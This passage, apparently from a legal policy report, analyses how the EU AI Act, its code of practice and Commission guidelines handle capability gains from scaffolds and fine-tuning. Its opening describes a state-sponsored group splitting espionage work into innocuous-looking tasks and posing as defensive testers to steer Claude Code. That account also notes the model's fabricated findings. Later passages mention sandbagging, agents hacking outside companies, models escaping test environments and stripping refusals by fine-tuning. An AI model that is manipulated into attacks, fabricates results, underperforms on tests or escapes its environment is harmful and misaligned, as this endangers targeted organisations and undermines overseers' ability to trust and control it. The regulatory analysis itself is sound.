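In the best-known attack run through a coding agent, the Chinese state-sponsored group mentioned earlier built a scaffold around Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

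The group's custom framework split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source security software, and the group wrote code mainly to connect them. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group changed the model's weights.

Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. The model's output overstated its findings and sometimes included made-up ones, such as login details that did not work, so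 the operators had to check its results. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Outside experts disagreed about how much of this to believe. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that help others recognise an attack. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first claimed thousands of requests per second, to say that there were thousands of requests in total, often several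 per second.

The complaints about evidence are fair, because Anthropic sells the product and outsiders cannot check its estimate of 80% to 90%. But the basic account was plausible even then. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack. The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents hacked outside companies make the account more plausible. The exact percentage makes no difference under the AI Act's use-based rules, which do not cover espionage however much of the work a model does.

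Suppose that the whole Act, as it now stands, had applied in September 2025. The main parties would have been in the following positions:

- **Anthropic** supplied Claude Code as a programming tool, and programming is not in Annex III. Unless the product's broad marketing had brought in a listed use, Anthropic would have had no high-risk duties for it, and so no duty under Article 9 to manage foreseeable misuse. Its duties as the maker of the underlying model are a separate matter.
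- **The attackers** gave the agent a new purpose, but Article 25 would have made them providers of a high-risk system only if that purpose was on the list. The ban on manipulation protects people, whereas the deception Anthropic describes was aimed at a model. The Act may not have applied to the group at all, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It is arguable whether this covers a foreign state's spying.
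- **The targets** neither supplied nor used the system, so they would have had no duties under the Act for it.

Putting espionage on the list would not have changed much, because spies would not comply with requirements such as filing technical documentation. The listing could have helped only by imposing duties on Anthropic, which could already monitor its accounts and shut them down. Its monitoring eventually detected the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

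Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar pattern across the whole Act. Its most specific and demanding duties to prevent misuse fall on the providers of systemic-risk models, while companies closer to the use mostly have general duties. Even deployers of high-risk systems do not have to anticipate new malicious uses of their agents under the Act.

The case also shows why banning the ability itself would be a mistake. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. A rule that barred such models from all hacking work would have taken a useful tool from the defenders, while attackers could have turned to an open-weight model.

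### How can the list grow?

The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 7 allows this only if the systems are intended for use in one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the systems already on the list.

When judging the risk, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, so a new kind of agent scaffold could strengthen the case for listing the use. The Commission must also consider harm that has already occurred, but it does not have to wait for harm before listing a use.

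The Commission could probably use this power to list AI tools that test the security of power grids, because critical infrastructure is an existing area. This would regulate the firms that sell such tools but do little about an attacker with a coding agent. Biological design belongs to no existing area, so adding it would require new legislation from the Parliament and the Council. A new prohibition would also require legislation, because Article 7 does not let the Commission add to Article 5.

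Article 112 requires the European Commission to review both lists every year. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for the first review. The report from that review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, had been published by 5 June 2026, when a Portuguese government website announced it in *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026).

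The Commission must separately evaluate whether entirely new areas are needed, by August 2028 and every four years after that. It can propose legislation sooner, but the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, while someone can build a new scaffold in days.

### Do other laws already cover these acts?

Defenders of use-case regulation can reply that a product safety law does not need to list crimes, because other laws already deal with them. Some of those laws apply before any damage occurs, which strengthens the argument.

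The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access to computers. It also requires them to criminalise making or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if the person intends them to be used that way. The espionage group's framework seems to qualify, so a prosecutor could in principle have acted before the first break-in, but the authorities would have had to discover the framework, prove what it was for and catch people who worked for a foreign state.

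Cybersecurity law instead protects the targets of attacks. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in important sectors to manage their cyber risks, and from December 2027 the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build secure digital products and fix their flaws. Neither a human hacker nor an old model in a new scaffold can exploit a repaired flaw, so these laws can work even if no regulator notices that the model has become more capable. They help less if agents find flaws faster than companies can repair them.

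Product liability works mainly through the threat of compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, which gives vendors a reason to add safeguards before release. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so the companies and agencies in the espionage case could not. A court would also probably not call a coding agent defective because spies had tricked it.

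The AI Act gives some weight to this argument. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider whether other EU law already provides effective prevention or redress, not counting claims for damages. Strong criminal and cybersecurity laws are therefore a reason to leave a use off the list.

But EU legislators did not think other laws were enough for sexual deepfakes. In the Omnibus's recitals, they acknowledge that the conduct it bans may already be criminal, and cite the scale of the abuse as one reason to act anyway. The new bans require the company that supplies an image generator to install safeguards before release, whereas a prosecution usually begins after someone has made the image.

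The case for acting early is even stronger for biological weapons. An international convention has prohibited them since 1975, and many countries criminalize their development, but a conviction would not stop an outbreak that had already begun. There is also no biological equivalent of a software update that could protect everyone within days. Someone would need to check a model for the dangerous ability before its release, and neither Annex III nor Article 5 gives anyone that task.

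## Do the EU's rules for general-purpose models oblige their makers to look ahead?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from its use-case rules, require makers of the most advanced models to check for dangerous abilities before release. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must test them and reduce the risks they find, whatever the models are later used for. A voluntary code of practice sets out how, including testing with tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The duty is fairly demanding, but it doesn't cover most weaker or specialised models, even when people greatly extend their abilities. It also depends heavily on what makers know about how people use their models.

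### Which models count?

A systemic-risk model must first be a general-purpose model. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold is still excluded if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model is included if its abilities are unusually broad.

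The model must also have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

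The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission writes on its page about agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

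A hypothetical case shows why designation matters. A company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold. A customer then builds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 6 on hacking tasks, so the model performs those tasks as well as one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The scaffold doesn't count as training, so the model stays below the threshold, and without designation its maker has no duties under Article 55. Another company has all of those duties because its model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, even though that model is worse at hacking.

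The Commission could designate the first model, but it would have to find out about the scaffold. It would also have to decide whether a customer's tools count as tools that the model "has access to", which is unclear. Finally, it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which are now well beyond what a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could do. A scaffolded model can perform as well as a model trained above the fixed compute threshold and still be far from the frontier.

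The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice have the opposite worry, that the threshold will cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 within a few years. They suggest remedies such as updating the threshold, adding thresholds based on capability, and making clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

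Both complaints can be right, since training compute is only a rough guide to ability. But limiting the duties to frontier risks would make it harder to catch abilities that older models gain downstream. An ability that only the best models had in 2025 is just as dangerous if a scaffold brings it out of a cheap open-weight model in 2027. A criminal might prefer a newer hosted model, but its maker can monitor accounts and block requests.

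### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they meet certain conditions and the model poses no systemic risk.

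The maker must tell builders about the model's capabilities and limitations, its intended tasks and how to integrate it into a product, and must keep this information up to date. This should help the recruitment firm choose a suitable model for its ranking tool. But Article 53 doesn't require the maker to search for dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed yet.

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to look ahead. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt.

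Because the article mentions use, a provider can't limit its assessment to what happens inside the company. But the article doesn't indicate how hard testers must try or which future uses they must consider.

### Which risks must a maker examine?

Those details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for companies that sign. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

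The chapter applies only to models, not to the systems people build from them. However, its recitals state that a maker's risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when people use it. This covers tools, scaffolds and extra computing time.

Signatories must always examine four risks:

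- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it might come about. The code lists possible sources of risk to consider, including a model's ability to work autonomously, its access to tools, how closely people supervise it, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

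Cyberattacks and biological weapons, which Annex III leaves out, are therefore central to these rules. Under the code, a maker has to examine cyber risks whatever its product is for.

### How hard must testers try?

Appendix 3.2 of the code covers elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its examples of suitable methods include extra computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

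The appendix sets two minimum standards for testers. They must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the company's risk scenarios. They must also test the model as people are expected to use it, for instance by giving it equivalent scaffolds and tools. The second standard covers systems the company plans or is considering. It also covers systems people already build on similar models, if the company knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

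So a maker has to test with scaffolds that users are likely to build, provided that something like them already exists. A company releasing a chat model today knows that people run OpenClaw and similar agents on models like its own. It could hardly rule out the same use, so it should test for the four risks with an equivalent scaffold. The standard on expected use would not cover a new kind of scaffold invented after the release. The standard on attackers might, but only if the attackers in the scenarios were skilled enough to invent it themselves.

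This gives companies some freedom to decide how demanding their tests are. For the protection of model weights, Samwald and colleagues specify one type of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They give no such description for elicitation. A company that imagines a lone amateur can justify much weaker tests than one that imagines a state-sponsored group, although the code's definition of cyber risk covers making attacks more damaging as well as easier.

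The code also leaves testing budgets open to interpretation. It requires that test teams have "adequate" computing power and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Since the models in AISI's hacking exercises kept improving with larger budgets, one company could miss abilities that another would find with a larger budget, even if both budgets counted as adequate.

Other requirements are firmer. Signatories must include open-ended testing, which goes beyond a fixed list of questions to look for unexpected behaviour. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. Independent outsiders must normally test the model too.

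A company can skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the model must score at most slightly higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. This saves work on minor releases, but models with equal scores in one setup can differ greatly in another, because some gain much more than others from a better scaffold. A reference model that predates the code also need not have been through the full assessment itself.

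Published test methods give some idea of current practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared disclosures by eight AI companies with Appendix 3.2. The techniques it found included flexible token limits in cyber tests and scoring that counted a model as successful if any of five attempts worked. A determined attacker could make many more attempts than that.

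### How large must the safety margin be?

Before release, a signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable. It defines measurable levels of risk, based on what the model can do, and decides which safeguards each level requires. It must then apply a safety margin to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that underestimated the model, and safeguards that people get around.

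This margin is close to the buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, and it is the most direct answer in EU law to downstream gains. A maker can assume that some scaffold will add to the model's capabilities, even if nobody can predict which one. But the code only requires the margin to be "appropriate" and doesn't set its size. A single figure would probably be a mistake because gains vary so much between models and tasks, but without one, the company that wants to release the model also chooses how cautious to be.

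Each signatory must at least send the AI Office a report on its model that justifies in detail why it accepts the risks and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company could state these conditions too vaguely to check, but it could also make them quite useful by writing, for example, that its conclusion fails if anyone gets the model to score above 60% on a named hacking test. If the company also published that figure, outside researchers could check whether this had happened.

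Several campaign groups object to this reliance on companies' own statements. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after the recent break-ins by their agents.

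If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, the company must take measures before it proceeds. It can add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold the model. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw or recall it. After taking these measures, it must assess the risks again.

### What forces a new assessment?

A signatory must update its report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples cover all four routes by which a finished model can gain ability:

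| Route | How testers can cover it before release | What can force a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model and attack its safeguards | Further training that materially changes its abilities |
| Tools | Give it tools like those users are expected to add | Access to additional tools |
| Scaffolds | Run it in equivalent scaffolds | A material change in how systems integrate the model |
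| Extra computing time | Vary the computing power for each task | A material increase in that computing power |

These triggers are much better than the Act's test for substantial modification, which applies only to systems already in the high-risk tier. They apply regardless of purpose, and they expressly allow an increase in computing time to count. Serious incidents can also force a new assessment, as can better test methods that show the old results were badly wrong.

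If a company changes its own model, for instance by adding a tool that materially increases the risks, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If something outside the company prompts the update, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip this if the model's abilities haven't changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe.

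Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, which they can tie to time, user access, computing power or new tools. They must also monitor the model after release.

A researcher might publish a scaffold that doubles a model's success rate on hacking exercises. The maker might notice after a week and finish a new assessment two months later, but attackers could copy the scaffold on the first day. Until the assessment is finished, protection would depend on the original safety margin and any emergency measures the maker takes. If the researcher kept the scaffold private, the maker might have no reason to reassess the model until the next routine update, and might not find the gain even then.

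### Who has signed, and what binds the rest?

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

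Article 55 binds the provider of any systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the code of practice. A provider that hasn't signed must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. It could argue that less thorough elicitation is enough, because Article 55 doesn't mention scaffolds or safety margins. The Commission could reply that the article requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that leading developers have accepted scaffolds and fine-tuning as part of it. The Commission would probably have the better case, but no court has ruled on this.

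The absence of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba from the signatories matters for downstream capability gains because all three have released popular open-weight models, which outsiders can modify most freely. But OpenAI and Mistral AI, which have both signed, have released open-weight models too.

### Wrappers nobody foresaw and weights nobody can recall

Even a conscientious maker can't foresee every wrapper, because one as simple as the Duke team's can be useful and there are too many small variations to try them all. The code allows for this by limiting the duty to what is reasonably foreseeable or known. A stricter rule would make companies responsible for inventions they could not have predicted, and might lead them to withhold useful models.

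The duty may also not apply before a model is released. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The code's commitments apply during development, but the code cannot widen the Act's scope.

Open-weight models pose a more serious problem because several of the code's remedies stop working once the model is released. A company can withdraw the model from its own website, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers, or restrict access or filter requests there. After a new assessment, it might be able to do little more than publish a warning, help others build defences or change its next model.

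The code therefore relies mostly on the original decision to release the model. Safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to distribute the model. The code suggests withholding the weights at first as one precaution. Since refusals are so easy to remove, a maker of open weights should assume that someone will remove them. It should judge the model mainly by what it can do without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and use a larger safety margin than it would for a closed model. The code allows for this reasoning but does not state it explicitly.

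### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

Some models with potentially dangerous abilities may fall outside the category. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They want its provider to have the duties in Article 55, but conclude that the provider does not currently seem to have them.

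The obstacle is the first stage of classification, which determines whether a model is general-purpose. The criterion in the Commission's guidelines is that a model can generate language, or images or video from text, but ESM3 works with protein data. The guidelines also give examples of models too narrow to qualify, including those trained only to play chess or to model weather patterns or physical systems. A model that isn't general-purpose can't be a systemic-risk model, so the Commission can't designate it. This is odd because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider when designating a model.

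Recital 98 arguably supports the opposite reading. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions.

But one of the paper's figures seems to be wrong. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, about ten times the guideline for general-purpose models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, that gives about 6.5 × 10^21, and even ten passes over the data would stay below the guideline of 10^23. The published figure fits the largest version much better, which has 98 billion parameters and is available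 only through a service with safety filters. The downloadable model therefore probably misses the Commission's criterion on compute as well as on language.

The evidence of danger is also limited. The paper acknowledges that its ratings for the seven steps are subjective, and it cites other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world risk. ESM3 is better evidence of a gap in the definition than of an urgent threat. But the gap affects other models too. Evo 2, the DNA model discussed earlier, doesn't generate human language either, so its makers probably have no duty under Article 55 to check whether fine-tuning can restore the abilities they tried to leave out.

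Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that do many different tasks within one field. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though the controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the EU.

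Revising the guidelines looks like the best first step, because the Commission can do it alone. The law would still be uncertain until a court ruled on the broader reading. Amending the Act would be safer but much slower. Neither would recover the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

### The Commission's position on agents

The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient" to cover agents. On its page about agents, it cites parts of the code that deal with autonomy, long-term planning, access to tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems, as well as the rule that tests must match likely attackers and expected uses. It also mentions safeguards, including ways to identify agents and monitor incidents involving them.

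This argument is convincing about coverage, because the maker of a systemic-risk model must consider how people use it in agents. A separate legal category for agents would add little, and lawyers would have to argue about which products belonged to it.

It is less convincing about how far the maker must look ahead. The Commission says its views are still preliminary, and it promises only to monitor developments and consider further strategies if necessary. It has invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. More detailed guidance could settle practical questions, such as how many scaffolds a maker should try and how much computing time is enough.

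The Commission's position can also split responsibility between companies because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, an agent and the model inside it may have different providers. The model's maker has to anticipate an agent it may never see. The company that builds the agent knows what it has added, but has no duties under Article 55 unless its changes make it the provider of a systemic-risk model.

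## When does someone who modifies a model take on its maker's duties?

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a downstream modifier (anyone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose model) becomes the changed model's provider only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of a significant change is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which hardly anyone does. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, and a scaffold takes none.

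No article of the AI Act sets out when someone who modifies a model takes on its maker's duties. Recital 97 mentions that people can fine-tune models into new ones, and Recital 109 limits the resulting duties. One could argue that modifiers never become model providers, because Article 25 deals only with changes to systems. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reject that reading with an example. Suppose a company fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only the original maker can be a provider, the company has no duty to test the result, and neither does the maker, which didn't do the fine-tuning. The Commission also thinks modifiers can become providers, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

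### The one-third rule in numbers

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, the same rule of thumb as in the ESM3 example. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The table compares that total with the smallest modification that reaches the one-third line and with a fairly large fine-tuning job. The costs are rough and assume a chip that has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second (about the speed of an H100), runs at 40% of that peak and costs $4 an hour.

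| Training | Tokens | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | $17.5 million |
| Modification at the one-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | $5.8 million |
| Fine-tuning job | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | $1,200 |

The fine-tuning job would have to be 5,000 times larger to reach the threshold at which a modifier takes on the maker's duties. Even the largest attack on the filtered protein models, which used 0.4% of the original training tokens, would have had to be roughly 80 times larger.

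The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on a third as many tokens as the maker did. The Commission wanted this result because it treats small and large models equally. As a side effect, the more data a maker uses, the more fine-tuning outsiders can do without becoming providers.

Some modifiers can't find out how much compute the original took. If they can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed line applies instead:

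- 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25)
- 3.3 × 10^22 operations for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23)

These fallback figures can be much stricter than the normal rule. The 70-billion-parameter model is below 10^25, so unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic-risk model, the fallback would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or about 79 billion tokens. That is 63 times lower than one-third of the compute actually used to train the model. A customer could therefore become a provider because the maker kept its compute figure secret, although the billion-token job would still be far too small to reach the fallback. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's earlier draft put the general-purpose threshold at 10^22, which would have made the lower fallback figure ten times stricter.

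Counting compute also misses ability that a modifier takes from another model. Someone can fine-tune a weak model on answers from a much stronger one, a technique called distillation. When providers add up a model's compute to see whether it passes 10^25, the guidelines let them leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. If the one-third rule were applied the same way, the modification's compute would look small because it would exclude the stronger model's training.

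Modifiers are most likely to cross the compute threshold through heavy reinforcement learning. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that everything after pretraining may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1. An outsider who did that much further training on a finished base model would use about two-thirds as much compute as the base model took, which is twice the one-third threshold. So the Commission has some reason to call the rule "primarily forward-looking" and to expect more modifiers to become providers over time.

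### What changes for a modifier who crosses the line

A modifier who becomes a provider must supply technical documentation covering only the modification, and a copyright policy and training summary covering only the new data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative.

The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55.

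A modifier who crosses the compute threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model therefore mostly takes on paperwork, and still doesn't have to look for dangerous abilities. The duties are serious for a model above 10^25 operations, but to take them on, a modifier would have to use a third of the original compute, which would cost at least $9 million on the same assumptions. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget, who could barely afford that.

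The maker's own changes follow a different rule. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, and it considers the model to be the same one whatever the maker does to it afterwards. The draft would have applied a one-third test to makers too, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version applies it only to downstream actors.

A maker's duties continue throughout a model's lifecycle. If the maker of a systemic-risk model spends $1,200 on fine-tuning it, the model remains subject to continuous risk assessment, but an outsider who does the same normally has no duties as a model provider.

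Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its maker's service are harder to classify. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may help decide who has modified the model. The maker normally keeps that control, so it may well remain responsible for the result. This would be sensible, since the maker can refuse to run the fine-tuning.

A company can also become a model's provider without modifying anything. If a maker outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there should count as the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg would also count companies that put their own brand on someone else's model. In their view, calling the model "PromptCompany-GPT" would make Prompt Company a provider, but a name unrelated to the company, such as "UnicornGPT", would not. The branding rule in Article 25 gives this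 view weak support because it covers only high-risk systems, and the view would make a company's duties depend on the name it chose.

### Could a cheap change still be "significant"?

The one-third compute figure is only indicative, so in principle a modification that uses little compute can still trigger the maker's duties. *General-purpose AI models* (CMS) treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also expects case-by-case assessment, and criticizes the guidelines as not specific enough.

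But the European Commission has also described the rule as if it were a fixed line. In its FAQ, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, but have no similar passage for the one-third rule. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a good argument against a fine.

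Suppose a company takes an open-weight systemic-risk model, spends a few hundred dollars removing its refusals, and sells the result as an "uncensored" assistant. This looks like a significant change in systemic risk. The company could reply that the model's abilities haven't changed, and that the Commission doesn't count safeguards when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a maker can't escape the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the model "still poses systemic risks" that the maker must reduce.

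The Commission has the better argument. Safeguards clearly affect how much risk people face once a model is on sale, even if they may not determine whether it belongs in the class. An explicit example in the guidelines would remove most of the doubt.

Even a broad reading of "significant change" would leave out many of the people who worry regulators most. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A criminal who fine-tunes a model at home isn't a provider, and a hobbyist who shares one online may not be one either. A company that fine-tunes a model only for its own use can still count as a provider if it uses the model in internal processes that affect people's rights, so the recruitment firm couldn't avoid the rule just by keeping its model in-house.

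A scaffold uses no training compute, so it can never reach the one-third line, however much ability it adds. The broader test doesn't help much because it applies to modifications of the model, and a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. The guidelines call fine-tuning only "one way" of modifying a model, so one could argue that scaffolding is another. But the Act's distinction between models and systems suggests that a company adding tools and memory has built a new system rather than modified the model.

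Companies seem to read the rules as leaving a model provider's duties with the original maker when they build on a model without changing it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents for work such as investment research. The platform chains prompts together, retrieves documents and turns questions into database queries, all without changing the underlying models. After taking legal advice, Unique AI concluded that the duties of a model provider stayed with companies such as OpenAI. That is probably correct, and the same reasoning would apply to a company that built an exceptionally good hacking agent without changing the underlying model.

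According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if its training pushed the model's total compute past 10^25 operations. They approved because this would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by splitting development between them. The final rules for modifiers don't include this test. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has added only 22% of the original compute. The finished model is above the systemic-risk threshold, but it isn't clear that anyone has to test it as a systemic-risk model.

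### Why did the Commission set the line so high?

The Commission favors a high threshold mainly because most businesses build on other companies' models, and it doesn't want to treat each of them as a model maker. It argues in the FAQ that this lets "the vast majority of developers" innovate without an excessive burden. This matters most for small firms. The recruitment firm might spend $1,200 on fine-tuning, and a lawyer could easily charge more than that to work out whether it had become a provider.

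Legal certainty is another reason. A company can estimate compute before it starts work, but it can discover a change in ability only by testing the finished model. A Commission spokesperson stressed at the launch that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether the general-purpose criterion covers their models, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The one-third rule has the same advantage of being fairly easy to check.

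Endal and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that use AI, object that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original compute. This is a fair objection in borderline cases, but those are very few. A firm that fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens could overestimate its compute a thousandfold and still be well below the actual threshold. Their stronger objection is that the threshold may miss changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's risks.

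The Commission reasons that a maker can't reasonably predict how systemic risk will change after a modification as large as a third of the original training, so the modifier should take on the maker's duties. By implication, the maker remains responsible for smaller changes. This fits the code of practice, which has makers of systemic-risk models test for fine-tuning attacks before release.

This division is sensible for closed models, whose makers can watch how customers use them and change the safeguards. It works less well for open-weight models, which their makers no longer control. It doesn't work at all for models below the systemic-risk class, because neither the maker nor the modifier has to look for dangerous abilities. The theory also depends on small changes being easier to predict than large ones, which the experiments on flawed code give reason to doubt.

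### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but would also treat a modifier as a provider if a "consequence scan" revealed major new risks. Their paper analyses the Commission's draft, but most of the argument applies to the final text too.

A consequence scan is a structured review of how a change might harm the people it affects. It borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail, then judges how severe, how frequent and how easy to notice each failure would be. The recruitment firm, for instance, would have to ask whether training the model on its old hiring decisions could lead it to mark down women, and whether anybody would notice.

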